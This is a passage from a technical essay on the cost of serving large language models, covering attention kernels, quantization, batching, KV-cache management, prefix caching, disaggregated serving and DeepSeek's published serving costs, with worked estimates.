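Suppose the first tile has scores of 2 and 0. Then m is 2 and ℓ is 1 + e^−2, or 1.135. If the next tile has a score of 3, m becomes 3 and ℓ becomes e^−1 × 1.135 + 1 = 1.418, the same as if the kernel had processed all three scores at once. The kernel also rescales the unfinished output by e^−1, so the final result is exact apart from rounding.

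In a training test with GPT-2, Dao and colleagues cut attention's memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and its time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though the arithmetic rose by 13%. Whole models sped up less. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with common software, but BERT, an older language model, trained only 15% faster than the existing speed record.

That was a one-time gain, and most of the work since has gone into adapting attention kernels to new chips. On Nvidia's H100, the second version of FlashAttention reached only 35% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 75% by overlapping data movement, matrix multiplication and softmax. Its kernel does not run on Nvidia's next chip, the B200, so another rewrite was needed.

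*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simple port would not have been enough because the B200 multiplies matrices twice as fast as the H100 but computes exponentials at the same rate per processor. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, the multiplication and the exponentials each take 1,024 clock cycles on the B200, whereas on the H100 the exponentials took half as long as the multiplication. The new kernel computes 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on other arithmetic units. It also skips the rescaling step unless the running maximum has risen enough to matter, and corrects for this at the end.

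FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 71% of the B200's peak. In the forward pass, the part that inference uses, it was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of Nvidia's cuDNN library. But Zadouri and colleagues add that newer versions of cuDNN have adopted many of the same techniques and perform similarly, so an operator who uses the current version already has most of the gain.

A successor from Meta and Colfax Research adds little for inference. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 on the B200, but that average includes training and attention in which tokens can see later tokens. Prefill in an ordinary language model uses only the forward pass, with each token seeing only earlier ones, and in that case the new kernel was 1.5% slower.

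In the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, attention is about 7% of the prefill arithmetic for a prompt of 8,192 tokens, so a kernel that makes attention 1.3 times as fast speeds up prefill by less than 2%. For a prompt of 131,072 tokens, attention is about 55% of the arithmetic and the gain is about 15%. These estimates assume that the model has 64 query heads per layer, as Llama 3 70B does, and that all of the arithmetic runs at the same speed.

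I would not count these kernels as a separate multiplier on top of better chips. Some of their savings come from letting software reach a new chip's advertised speed, so a comparison of two chips that each run well-tuned kernels already includes that part.

### Attention during decode

Decoding needs a different way of dividing the work because each conversation has only one new query at a time. FlashAttention splits its work by query and by conversation, so with one conversation most of the GPU is idle. In *Flash-Decoding for long-context inference*, Dao, Haziza and colleagues (2023) report that FlashAttention uses less than 1% of the GPU in this case.

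Their solution is to split the cache's keys and values into chunks. Each processor computes attention over one chunk, along with an extra number that records the size of its softmax sum. A second, short kernel uses these numbers to weight the partial results and add them up, with the same arithmetic as the running softmax. On very long contexts, attention became up to 50 times as fast, and CodeLlama 34B as a whole generated tokens up to 8 times as fast. If both figures come from the same setting, Amdahl's law implies that attention previously took about 89% of the time for each step.

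A multiple like 50 mostly reflects a poor starting point. FlashAttention-4 originally lacked cache splitting, and engineers at the cloud company Modal found that it was generally slower on B200s than FlashAttention-2. They added cache splitting, which raised the rate at which the kernel read the cache from 0.83 TB/s to as much as 4.37 TB/s (Frye, Feng and Wang, 2026, *Making FlashAttention-4 faster for inference*). This 5.3-fold gain came from restoring a technique that was already two years old. (Their headline gives the gain as 4.37, apparently mistaking the rate for the ratio.) They also added 8-bit inputs, which halve the data but made attention only 1.13 to 1.16 times as fast. They suspect that the softmax limits the speedup because it still runs at higher precision.

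Well-tuned decode kernels can gain little more by reading memory faster. *PAT* (2025) measured decode attention at 83% to 86% of memory bandwidth on an A100, and at 92% to 94% in another set of tests, using batch sizes that kept the whole chip busy. In the worked example with 64 requests, the cache is 55% of what the chip reads, so raising bandwidth use for those reads from 83% to 94% would make the whole step about 7% faster. Larger savings in attention have to come from reading less cache data.

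### Storing weights in 4 bits

Quantization replaces each number with a short code and gives every block of numbers a shared scale, so the original is roughly *code × scale*. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, a code can stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix also has a 32-bit scale (*ScaleSweep*, 2026). The block scales raise the size to 4.5 bits per number.

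Suppose the largest number in a block is 12. The scale is then 2, so 12 becomes the largest code, 6. A 7.4 in the same block becomes 3.7, which rounds to 4 and comes back as 8. A 0.4 becomes 0.2, which rounds to 0. One large number therefore makes the others in its block less accurate, and small blocks limit how many numbers it affects.

GPTQ and AWQ are two widely used methods for choosing the codes. GPTQ runs sample text through the model and chooses codes that keep each layer's output close to the original. As it rounds weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to offset the rounding errors. Before rounding, AWQ rescales the weights to reduce the rounding error in those that matter most for large activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes from its input). Both methods usually leave the activations at 16 bits.

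The kernel then has to multiply 4-bit weights by 16-bit activations, which the GPU's matrix units can't do directly. Expanding the weights to 16 bits and writing them to memory would allow an ordinary multiplication, but the chip would have to read 16 bits per weight again, so nothing would be saved.

The Marlin kernel expands each 4-bit weight to 16 bits in the processor's registers and uses it immediately, without writing the expanded version to memory. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes the trick that makes this expansion fast. In the 16-bit format, the lowest bits of the number 1,024 are zero, so placing a 4-bit code q there produces 1,024 + q. Subtracting 1,024 then gives q without a slow conversion. Marlin also expands weights while the next ones are loading from memory. According to *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization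 All You Need?* (2025), Marlin's developers measured close to the ideal fourfold speedup over 16-bit multiplication for batches of up to 16 to 32.

Other groups have found that the gain disappears in larger batches:

- *MatGPTQ* (2026) reports that its own low-bit kernels, which are competitive with Marlin at small batches, become slower than 16-bit multiplication at a batch size of around 32.
- *LMDeploy Accelerates Mixed-Precision LLM Inference with TurboMind* (2025), which presents a rival kernel, found Marlin up to 20.3% slower than 16-bit multiplication at a batch size of 64. The rival only broke even.
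- In *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), the advantage of quantized weights had shrunk by a batch size of 64 and was gone by 256.

The crossover point depends on the chip and the kernel, but the cause is the same. These kernels still do their arithmetic in 16 bits, so once arithmetic limits their speed, reading fewer bytes no longer helps and unpacking adds work.

The gain can also fail to carry over to another chip. In Chen's tests on the L4, Marlin, which was written for an older generation of chips, made decode only 1.4 times as fast, while the kernels tuned for the L4's generation made it 3.6 times as fast.

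### Computing in 8 and 4 bits

Kernels for FP8 (an 8-bit format) and NVFP4 can quantize activations as well as weights and, on chips that support it, multiply them in low precision. Unlike weight-only kernels, they help with prefill and large batches. According to *ReSET* (2026), the B200 does arithmetic about four times as fast in NVFP4 as in 16-bit precision.

Faster kernels speed up a whole model less than they speed up single layers. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) introduces 4-bit kernels for the B200 that ran single layers up to 3.6 times as fast as 16-bit ones, but the whole model only up to 2.2 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that would mean the layers they sped up had taken about three-quarters of the 16-bit model's running time.

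Operators who already use FP8 have even less to gain from moving to 4 bits. Patel and colleagues measured Nvidia's GB300 racks at up to 100 times the performance of an H100 system when the racks used 4-bit weights, and up to 65 times when they used 8-bit weights. This suggests that moving from 8 to 4 bits multiplies performance by about 1.5, though the two maximums may come from different operating points.

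### How much accuracy does quantization cost?

A kernel that makes answers worse doesn't fully count as a saving, because we are comparing costs at a given level of performance. At 8 bits, the loss seems negligible. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic et al., 2024) tested several formats on the Llama 3.1 models, with more than 500,000 evaluations according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026). FP8 was within the margin of error of the 16-bit original, and 8-bit integers lost 1% to 3% per task. Integer weights at 4 bits, with activations left at 16 bits, did about as well as 8-bit integers.

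Computing in 4 bits is harder. Egiazarian and colleagues found that NVFP4 and a similar format, MXFP4, both lose accuracy. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 values and restricts scales to powers of two. With simple methods, it lost about 10% of the original accuracy. With a version of GPTQ adapted to these formats, large models recovered 98% to 99% of their original accuracy in either format.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the developers of a family of open models test their own releases, reports an average loss from NVFP4 of 0.6 points for a model with 375 billion parameters and 1.1 points for one with 32 billion. The losses were larger in competition mathematics. On AIME 2026, the larger model scored 95.1% with FP8 and 93.6% with NVFP4, while the smaller one dropped from 93.9% to 91.1%. AIME has few problems, so these differences are uncertain, but *ReSET* gives a reason to expect them, since small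 errors can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. The tests in *K2-Horizon* also use short contexts, so they don't show how the models perform near their context limit.

*K2-Horizon* traces the loss to the activations. The loss disappeared with 4-bit weights and 8-bit or 16-bit activations. This combination suits decode at moderate batch sizes, where memory reads limit speed and faster arithmetic would help little.

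Score differences of a point or so are easy to confuse with effects of the test setup. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which five serving engines ran the same reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the scores differed by up to 16.6 points. In one of Verma's own experiments, three rules for extracting the final answer from identical outputs gave scores between 54.6% and 90.4%. A reported accuracy loss from quantization therefore means little unless the engine, prompt and scoring stayed the same.

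### What 4-bit weights save per token

In the worked example, the model stores its weights in 8 bits, and reading memory takes all of the time. The table shows the effect of storing the weights in 4 bits with the cache unchanged, again at 8,192 tokens of context per request. The last column uses the 4.5 bits per weight that NVFP4 actually needs.

| Requests in the batch | Weights' share of bytes read | Speedup at 4 bits | Speedup at 4.5 bits |
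|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.96 times | 1.75 times |
| 8 | 87% | 1.77 times | 1.61 times |
| 32 | 62% | 1.45 times | 1.37 times |
| 64 | 45% | 1.29 times | 1.24 times |

The gain shrinks as the batch grows because the caches stay the same size. A benchmark with one user and a short prompt would run nearly twice as fast, while a busy provider would save 20% to 22% per token.

The table omits a second saving. Smaller weights leave more memory for caches, so the largest possible batch grows from 81 requests to 108. When the memory is full, each user gets about 44 tokens a second in both cases, but the cost per million tokens falls from $0.23 to $0.17, a factor of 1.32.

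The smaller weights sometimes let a model fit on fewer chips. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B on A100s with 80 GB of memory each. At 16 bits, the weights take up 140 GB and need at least two chips, but at 4 bits they take up 35 GB and fit on one. The model then no longer has to exchange data between chips, which can save more than the quantization itself.

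### Launches, fusion and TileRT

Besides attention and matrix multiplication, each pass includes time spent starting and finishing kernels and moving data between them. According to *ForgeMegakernel* (2026), common serving engines launch 280 to 448 separate kernels for each decoded token on an H100. Starting and finishing them makes a decode step take 1.06 to 1.45 times as long as a single continuous kernel that moves the same data. Passing intermediate results between the separate kernels through main memory takes about a fifth of the time per token.

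Kernel fusion reduces both launch overhead and memory traffic by combining operations, so that the chip loads the data once and performs several operations on it before writing the result. FlashAttention, for example, fuses two matrix multiplications and a softmax. Replaying a recorded sequence of kernel launches, which Chen tested on the H100, helps less. It reduces the host processor's work, but the kernels remain separate and the on-chip memory still loses its contents between them.

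TileRT, the engine from the first section, takes fusion about as far as possible by running decode as one continuous kernel. According to SemiAnalysis, some groups of threads only load data, others only compute and others only exchange data with other chips, so all three happen at once. Intermediate results move through on-chip memory. During attention, one of the eight GPUs selects which earlier tokens to read, while the other seven do the rest.

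In August 2026, SemiAnalysis measured TileRT running GLM-5 on eight B200s, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. With 8-bit weights, one user received 340 tokens a second, three times the best earlier 8-bit result of 114. The best earlier result overall was 181 tokens a second, on a GB300 system with 4-bit weights.

The gain in speed made very fast service cheaper, but not tokens in general. TileRT serves one request at a time and processed about 160 tokens a second per GPU, counting both input and output. A conventional engine on the GB300 system, serving 12 requests at once, processed about 240 per GPU and still gave each user 154 a second. But a GB300 costs more per hour than a B200, so the gap in cost is narrower than the gap in throughput. SemiAnalysis found that TileRT was up to twice as fast as conventional engines at the same cost per output token.

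In the worked example, launches take about 1.3 milliseconds per token, using Erdil's estimate of 4 microseconds per launch and 320 steps per token. At one end of the curve, with 64 requests on one chip, reading takes 19.5 milliseconds, so removing the launches makes decode about 7% faster. At the other end, with one request spread over eight chips, reading takes only 1.1 milliseconds and exchanges between chips take another 2.2, so removing the launches makes decode about 39% faster.

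TileRT also needs a lot of engineering for each model. It supports only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, apart from a private version for a Xiaomi model. Changing a model's attention or routing invalidates much of the compiled schedule. Xiaomi and Z.ai, the developer of GLM, already use TileRT for premium fast services. SemiAnalysis reports that AI coding agents speed up the tuning, but that new kinds of transformation still need an expert.

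## How much do batching, cache management and splitting work across chips save?

Kernels determine how long each pass through the model takes, and the serving system determines how many requests share that pass. In the worked example, going from 1 request to 64 per pass cut the cost of a million tokens from $7.43 to $0.25, about thirtyfold. The example assumed that all 64 requests were the same length and ready at the same moment. Real requests arrive at random times, with prompts and answers of very different lengths, so much of the work on serving systems has gone into keeping the batch full.

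### Changing the batch after every pass

Early serving systems ran requests in groups and waited for every request in a group to finish before starting the next. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues call this request-level batching in *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (2024). Suppose four requests need answers of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. The group runs for 1,000 decode passes, which could produce 4,000 tokens, but the answers total only 1,600. With short contexts, a pass takes nearly as long for one request as for four, so the other 60% of the capacity is lost.

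Orca, a serving system from 2022, instead updates the batch after every pass, so finished requests leave immediately and waiting ones take their place. In the example, this could raise output by up to 2.5 times if there is always a queue. Engineers now usually call this continuous batching.

Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, give an indirect measure of what continuous batching saved. At similar latency, their system, vLLM, handled up to 22 times as many requests per second as FasterTransformer, an engine with request-level batching, and up to 8 times as many as a version of Orca that used continuous batching but wasted memory in the same way as FasterTransformer. If both maximums come from the same test, continuous batching accounts for a factor of about 2.75 and better use of memory accounts for the rest.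 They wrote this version of Orca themselves because the original wasn't publicly available.

### Storing the cache in small blocks

Continuous batching can only fill the batch if there is memory for every request's KV cache. Older systems stored each cache in one unbroken stretch of memory. They reserved enough space for the longest possible answer because an answer's length isn't known in advance.

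Kwon and colleagues give the example of a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100 with 40 GB of memory. The weights take up 26 GB and leave about 12 GB for caches, enough for 15,700 tokens at 800 KB each. A system that reserves 2,048 tokens per request can therefore run only seven requests at once, even if most of them stop after a few hundred tokens. In the systems they tested, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held actual tokens.

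PagedAttention, the technique behind vLLM, is based on how operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens, which can be anywhere in memory, and keeps a table of where each request's blocks are. A request gets a new block only when its last one is full, so it wastes at most 15 tokens' worth of space. If memory runs out, vLLM removes the most recent request's cache and later restores it, either from a copy in the host computer's memory or by recomputing it.

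Looking up scattered blocks made the attention kernel 20% to 26% slower than FasterTransformer's, but the larger batch more than made up for this. With the 13-billion-parameter model, vLLM ran 4.3 times as many requests at once as the version of Orca that reserved memory for the maximum length.

That system was easy to beat, so Kwon and colleagues also built an ideal version of Orca that was given the length of every answer in advance. vLLM handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many requests per second as this version on a set of real chatbot conversations. The advantage was smaller for a 175-billion-parameter model with short requests, running on eight GPUs with plenty of spare memory, because both systems could run large batches and were limited by the speed of arithmetic.

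In the worked example, the chip has room for 81 requests with 8,192 tokens of context each. If the same waste left only 20.4% to 38.2% of that space usable, the chip could run 16 to 31 requests, at a cost of about $0.60 to $0.37 per million tokens. Running all 81 cuts the cost to $0.23, a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. But each user then receives only about 45 tokens a second, compared with 87 in a batch of 16. An operator who keeps batches small to sell fast service would save little or nothing.

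### Splitting long prompts

Larger batches worsened the delays that new prompts caused for other users. Orca and early vLLM ran prefill for a new prompt as soon as there was memory for it, and every other user had to wait. In the worked example, prefill for an 8,192-token prompt takes about a quarter of a second at peak arithmetic speed, and a decode pass for 64 requests takes 19.5 milliseconds. Each new prompt would therefore delay every other user by the time it takes to generate about 13 tokens. Agrawal and colleagues saw vLLM stall for several seconds with a 34-billion-parameter model on two A100s.

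Their scheduler, Sarathi-Serve, splits prompts into chunks and gives each pass a budget of, say, 512 tokens:

1. Add one token for every request that is in decode.
2. Fill the remaining budget with the next chunk of a prompt that is already in progress.
3. If there is still room, begin a new prompt.
4. Run all of this in a single pass.

The chunks use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle while the chip reads weights and caches. In the worked example, arithmetic for the 64 decode tokens takes about 2 of each pass's 19.5 milliseconds, and a 512-token chunk adds roughly 15 to 17. Ideally, the chip could therefore process the whole prompt over 16 passes, in about 0.31 seconds, without slowing anyone else's answer.

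Splitting prefill into chunks of 512 tokens made it up to 25% slower with the 34-billion-parameter model, but chunks of 2,048 tokens added almost no time. The exact size also matters, because GPUs multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size. In some cases, a chunk of 257 tokens took 32% longer than one of 256.

Agrawal and colleagues measured how many requests per second Sarathi-Serve and vLLM could handle while keeping 99% of the gaps between tokens below a limit. Sarathi-Serve handled 3.7 times as many as vLLM with a limit of 0.2 seconds, and 1.65 times as many with a limit of one second. Under tight limits, raising vLLM's maximum batch size from 32 to 64 or 128 made little difference, because stalls pushed the gaps past the limit before vLLM could use the memory that PagedAttention had freed.

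Chunking removed the stalls. In a test with scientific papers as prompts, mixing prefill and decode in the same pass without chunking left the longest 1% of gaps between tokens at 1.38 seconds or more. Adding chunking cut this threshold to 0.17 seconds, while the median wait for the first token rose only from 3.78 to 3.90 seconds.

Chunks of equal size also help when a model's layers are split between servers, with each server passing its results to the next. If one batch contains a long prompt and the next doesn't, the second server alternates between waiting and falling behind. For a 180-billion-parameter model on two servers joined by ordinary Ethernet, Sarathi-Serve handled 3.6 times as many requests as vLLM under a tight latency limit and 1.48 times as many under a loose one.

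### Reusing the start of a prompt

A system can also reduce prefill by reusing keys and values it has already computed. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the second can reuse the first's cache and start its prefill at token 5,001. This doesn't make the answer less accurate. But if a single word near the beginning changes, the saved keys and values from that word onward can't be reused.

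RadixAttention, introduced with the serving engine SGLang, keeps the caches of earlier requests in a tree, where requests with the same opening share a branch. For a new request, the engine reuses the cache up to the first token that differs. When memory runs low, it discards the least recently used branches. Companies that sell access to models call the same idea prompt caching and charge less for input tokens found in the cache.

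Kwon and colleagues tested an early form of prefix caching on translation requests that all began with the same instructions and examples. vLLM's throughput was 1.67 times that of an idealized version of Orca when the shared opening was 80 tokens long, and 3.58 times when it was 341 tokens. Part of that gain came from better memory use rather than from avoiding repeated computation.

AI agents gain far more from caching, because an agent calls the model again after every action and sends the entire history each time. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens. Without caching, the model processes 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, then 6,000 and so on, for a total of 2.55 million. With a perfect cache, it processes only the new tokens each turn, for a total of 100,000, which is a reduction by a factor of 25.5. For n equal turns, caching reduces the tokens processed by a factor of (n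 + 1) ÷ 2, so the saving grows with the length of the task.

The customer's saving depends on the hit rate, the share of input tokens found in the cache:

*average input price = hit rate × cached price + (1 − hit rate) × full price*

In early 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1 and $0.14 for cached ones. At those prices, the input for the 50-turn task would have cost $1.40 without caching and about $0.40 with it. Caching cuts the number of tokens processed 25-fold but the price only 3.5-fold, because DeepSeek still charged about a quarter of the full price for each cached token.

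SemiAnalysis has built a benchmark called AgentX from recorded sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The median input is 140,000 tokens, and the theoretical median hit rate is 99.2%. For a request with exactly these values, the model would have to process only 1,120 new tokens. In the 70-billion-parameter model of the worked example, that would cut the arithmetic for prefill by a factor of about 80. (The number of tokens falls 125-fold, but the new ones still have to attend to the whole context.)

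The 99.2% hit rate is a ceiling because it assumes every reusable cache is still available when the agent needs it. In practice, an engine may have discarded the cache while the agent was waiting for a tool, or the next request may go to a server that doesn't have it. If the hit rate drops to 95%, the engine has to process about six times as many tokens.

Prefix caching does not reduce the cost of decode, which still rises as the context grows. In the worked example, reading the KV cache would cost about $2.40 per million output tokens at 140,000 tokens of context, compared with $0.14 at 8,192. The memory left after loading the weights has room for only four 140,000-token requests.

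Keeping the caches of paused conversations in GPU memory would therefore leave less room for active ones, so Kwon and colleagues discarded the caches between turns. Newer systems move them to the server's main memory and then to solid-state disks. SemiAnalysis describes one such system, Mooncake Store, which pools the caches of many servers so that any of them can use a saved prefix. DeepSeek keeps its caches on disk, and its *open infra index* lists a peak read speed of over 40 GiB/s per server. At that speed, the 1.34 GB cache of an 8,192-token prompt would load in about 31 milliseconds, an eighth of the time the chip in the worked example needs to compute it.

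Some recent models make cached work harder to reuse. Most attention layers in Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, keep a fixed-size running summary instead of keys and values for every token. An engine can't rewind this summary to an earlier point in the text, so it has to save copies along the way. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, where an agent's next turn usually begins.

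Many published cost figures leave out prefix reuse. Patel and colleagues tested with random text and caching switched off, and present the resulting costs as a baseline that real services should match or beat. That baseline seems right for chatbots, but its input costs could be many times too high for coding agents. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* now uses AgentX to compare chips. In AgentX, most of each request comes from the cache, and the speed of moving caches affects the result.

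### Running prefill and decode on separate chips

Chunked prefill helps prefill and decode share a chip more smoothly, but they still compete for it. In *DistServe*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave each phase its own GPUs, an approach called disaggregated serving. A prefill GPU processes the prompt, produces the first token and sends the KV cache to a decode GPU, which generates the rest of the answer. Other groups developed similar systems around the same time, including Splitwise.

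In one example, a single A100 runs a 13-billion-parameter model with 512-token prompts and 64-token answers. At least 90% of requests must meet two limits, one on the wait for the first token and one on the time per token after that. Within those limits, a GPU that handles both prefill (processing the prompt) and decode (generating the answer) can serve about 1.6 requests a second. A GPU can serve 5.6 if it handles only prefill and 10 if it handles only decode. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU can therefore serve 10 requests a second together, or 3.3 per GPU, which is about twice the rate of a GPU that handles both phases.

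Latency limits have this effect because they force an operator to leave capacity idle. If prompts arrive at random and each takes D seconds to process, then at a utilization of u (the fraction of time that the GPU is busy)

*average time to first token = D + D × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))*

If each prompt takes 0.25 seconds to process, the average wait in the queue is 0.13 seconds when the GPU is busy half the time and 1.1 seconds when it is busy 90% of the time. A mixed system needs enough GPUs to meet whichever limit is harder to meet. With separate groups, the operator can choose how many GPUs to use for each phase and how to split the model across them.

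Moving the cache can cause a significant delay if the network is slow. The 1.34 GB cache from the worked example would take 0.43 seconds to move over the 25-gigabit links between the servers that Zhong and colleagues used, which is longer than the prefill takes. Over a 400-gigabit link it would take about 27 milliseconds. Zhong and colleagues avoided the slow links by placing matching parts of the prefill and decode systems in the same server. Transfers then took less than 0.1% of the total time, even for a model with 175 billion parameters.

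DistServe handled 2.0 to 4.6 times as many chatbot requests as vLLM, which at the time processed each prompt without splitting it, 4.3 times as many summary requests and 5.7 times as many code-completion requests. It handled 1.6 to 7.4 times as many chatbot requests as an engine with chunked prefill. The 7.4 figure seems to come from the 13-billion-parameter model, since Zhong and colleagues say the chunked-prefill engine did better with larger models. With 66 billion parameters, DistServe handled only 1.6 times as many code-completion requests and 1.8 times as many summary requests as that engine.

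The results of the three papers look much more modest when the comparison is harder:

| Change | Easier comparison | Gain | Harder comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache in blocks | Orca, reserving the maximum length | 2.7 to 8 times | Orca, knowing every length | 1.7 to 2.7 times |
| Chunked prefill, 34B model | vLLM, 0.2-second limit | 3.7 times | vLLM, one-second limit | 1.65 times |
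| Separate chips | vLLM without chunks | 2.0 to 5.7 times | Engine with chunks, 66B model | 1.6 to 1.8 times |

Multiplying the lowest figures in the last column gives a combined gain of about 4.5 times over continuous batching alone, though this is only a rough guide because the papers used different models, chips and limits. The figure applies to services that promise quick responses. For overnight jobs, where nobody is waiting, Zhong and colleagues suggest that chunked prefill on shared chips may be better, since it keeps the arithmetic units busy in every pass. They suggest the same for operators with too few GPUs to divide in the right proportion. Agrawal and colleagues add that separate prefill chips leave much of their memory unused, because only the decode chips store caches for long.

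All three papers were out by March 2024, a month before the price data of Gundlach and colleagues begin. They attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall in prices to technical progress other than hardware. The three techniques can explain part of that fall only if sellers were slow to adopt them. Slow adoption is plausible, particularly for disaggregated serving, which needs fast networks and complex software.

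By early 2026, Patel and colleagues found that disaggregated serving of DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia chips beat a single server at almost every level of interactivity. On AMD's MI355X, it did better only with large batches and slow service, and did worse at higher speeds. Based on their models, they expected much better results on the MI355X, and they blame AMD's software for communication between chips. Disaggregated serving can therefore raise costs on one company's chips even if it saves money on another's.

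### Spreading one model over many chips

The worked example used a dense model, whose weights are shared by every request in the batch. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are mixture-of-experts models, so sharing is harder. Each layer has 256 experts, and a router sends each token to 8 of them. In a batch of 64 tokens, each expert receives only two on average, so the chip reads that expert's weights to do very little work. An average of 64 tokens per expert would require a batch of 2,048.

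Expert parallelism makes such batches possible by placing different experts on different chips. The system sends each token to the chips that hold its experts, then sends the results back. When this spans dozens of chips, it is called wide expert parallelism.

R1 has about 670 billion parameters, or 670 GB at 8 bits each. With 32 chips, an operator could form four groups of eight, each with its own copy of the model, and every chip would have to hold and read about 84 GB of weights. A single group of 32 needs only one copy, so each chip holds and reads about 21 GB. (Patel and colleagues compare the group of 32 with five groups of eight, but that would take 40 chips.)

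Because each chip holds a smaller share of the weights, it has more room for caches and more time to read them. The table shows how much cache data each chip can read per pass if it has the memory and bandwidth of the B200 in the worked example. At a fixed context length, the amount of cache data is proportional to the number of requests.

| Tokens per second for each user | Four groups of eight | One group of 32 | Gain |
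|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 96 GB | 159 GB | 1.7 times |
| 60 | 50 GB | 112 GB | 2.3 times |
| 80 | 16 GB | 79 GB | 4.9 times |

These are upper bounds that leave out the time spent on arithmetic and network communication. They also assume a batch large enough to use every expert. At low speeds, the chips have time to read their entire memory in each pass, so the only gain is the extra space. At higher speeds, the groups of eight spend most of each pass reading weights and have little time left to read caches.

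In this way, adding chips to a group can raise the output of each chip. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) cites measurements by the AI company Perplexity in which throughput per server rose with the number of servers in the group. In Erdil's model of dense systems, by contrast, extra chips increase speed but also raise the cost per token.

Three conditions have to hold for this to work:

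- The batch has to be large. With few requests, some experts receive several tokens and others none. Patel and colleagues say that tensor parallelism, which gives every chip a slice of every expert, is then usually better because it divides the work equally.
- The load has to be even. Every chip waits for the busiest one before the next layer can start, so if that chip has 1.5 times the average load, the group as a whole is idle for a third of the time.
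- The links have to be fast. Every chip sends tokens to every other chip at each mixture-of-experts layer. Nvidia's NVLink carries 900 GB/s per GPU in each direction, while the networks between servers usually carry 50 to 100 GB/s.

The first condition fails when each user is served very quickly. Patel and colleagues compared ordinary B200 servers, in which NVLink connects eight GPUs, with a rack in which it connects 72. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a GPU in the ordinary servers. At 130 tokens a second, the difference nearly disappeared, because the batches were so small that eight GPUs could handle the work about as well.

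### DeepSeek's production system

DeepSeek used all of these methods in the service whose daily costs it published in early 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the company's description. Prefill runs on groups of four servers (32 GPUs), and each GPU holds nine of a layer's experts. Decode runs on groups of 18 servers (144 GPUs), and each GPU holds two. In both cases, the experts include 32 spare copies that help spread the load. Every GPU also holds a copy of one additional expert that processes all tokens.

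DeepSeek splits each batch in two and computes one half while the other is in transit, which hides the network delay. Separate load balancers even out requests, cache sizes and expert load across GPUs.

According to the published averages, an eight-GPU server produced 14,800 output tokens a second and each user received about 21, so each GPU was serving about 88 requests at once. A group of 144 GPUs therefore served almost 12,700 requests at once, and each copy of an expert received about 350 tokens per pass. With the same load per GPU, a group of eight would have given each expert only about 22.

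Even so, the system generated tokens well below the speed that memory bandwidth allowed. An H800 can read its entire 80 GB in about 24 milliseconds, but a user waited about 48 milliseconds for each token. At least half of that time must have gone to something other than reading memory once, such as arithmetic, communication or waiting for other chips.

The day's totals can also be used to estimate how many servers prefill and decode each needed. DeepSeek's service read 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion, or 56.3%, came from the cache on disk, and it wrote 168 billion output tokens. During prefill, a server handled 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached ones. At these rates, prefill would have needed about 95 servers for the full day and decode about 131. The sum matches the reported average of 226.75 servers almost exactly.

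| Phase | Servers | Cost per day | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 95 | about $36,700 | $0.06 per input token counted, $0.14 per uncached one |
| Decode | 131 | about $50,400 | $0.30 |

If cached tokens cost nothing and all other tokens cost the same, processing the entire input from scratch would have raised the day's bill from $87,000 to about $134,000, so prefix caching saved up to 35% of that larger bill. The true saving is probably lower, because storing the cache on disk costs money and cached tokens come at the start of a prompt, where attention takes the least arithmetic. The saving would be much larger at the hit rates of coding agents.

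The Edge Malaysia's *China's DeepSeek says theoretical profit margin is 545% for its AI models* (2025) and other news reports gave the margin as profit divided by cost. Gross margin is usually stated as a share of revenue, which makes DeepSeek's theoretical margin 84.5%. That percentage is the one to compare with the 45% that Patel and colleagues estimated as the upper limit for Crusoe's output tokens.

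The theoretical revenue doesn't account for free use of DeepSeek's website and app, V3's much lower prices or the discounts at night. DeepSeek would have covered its GPU costs by collecting 15.5% of that revenue, but it didn't say how much it collected. The costs include only GPU rental, not staff, research or model training.

DeepSeek's account also doesn't compare its system with a simpler one on the same chips, so it can't show how much the design itself saved. Atlas Cloud claims that it "significantly surpasses" ordinary vLLM, but gives no measurement of vLLM. The models also have unusually small caches, and each GPU could not have run 88 requests with larger ones.

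### Newer accounts

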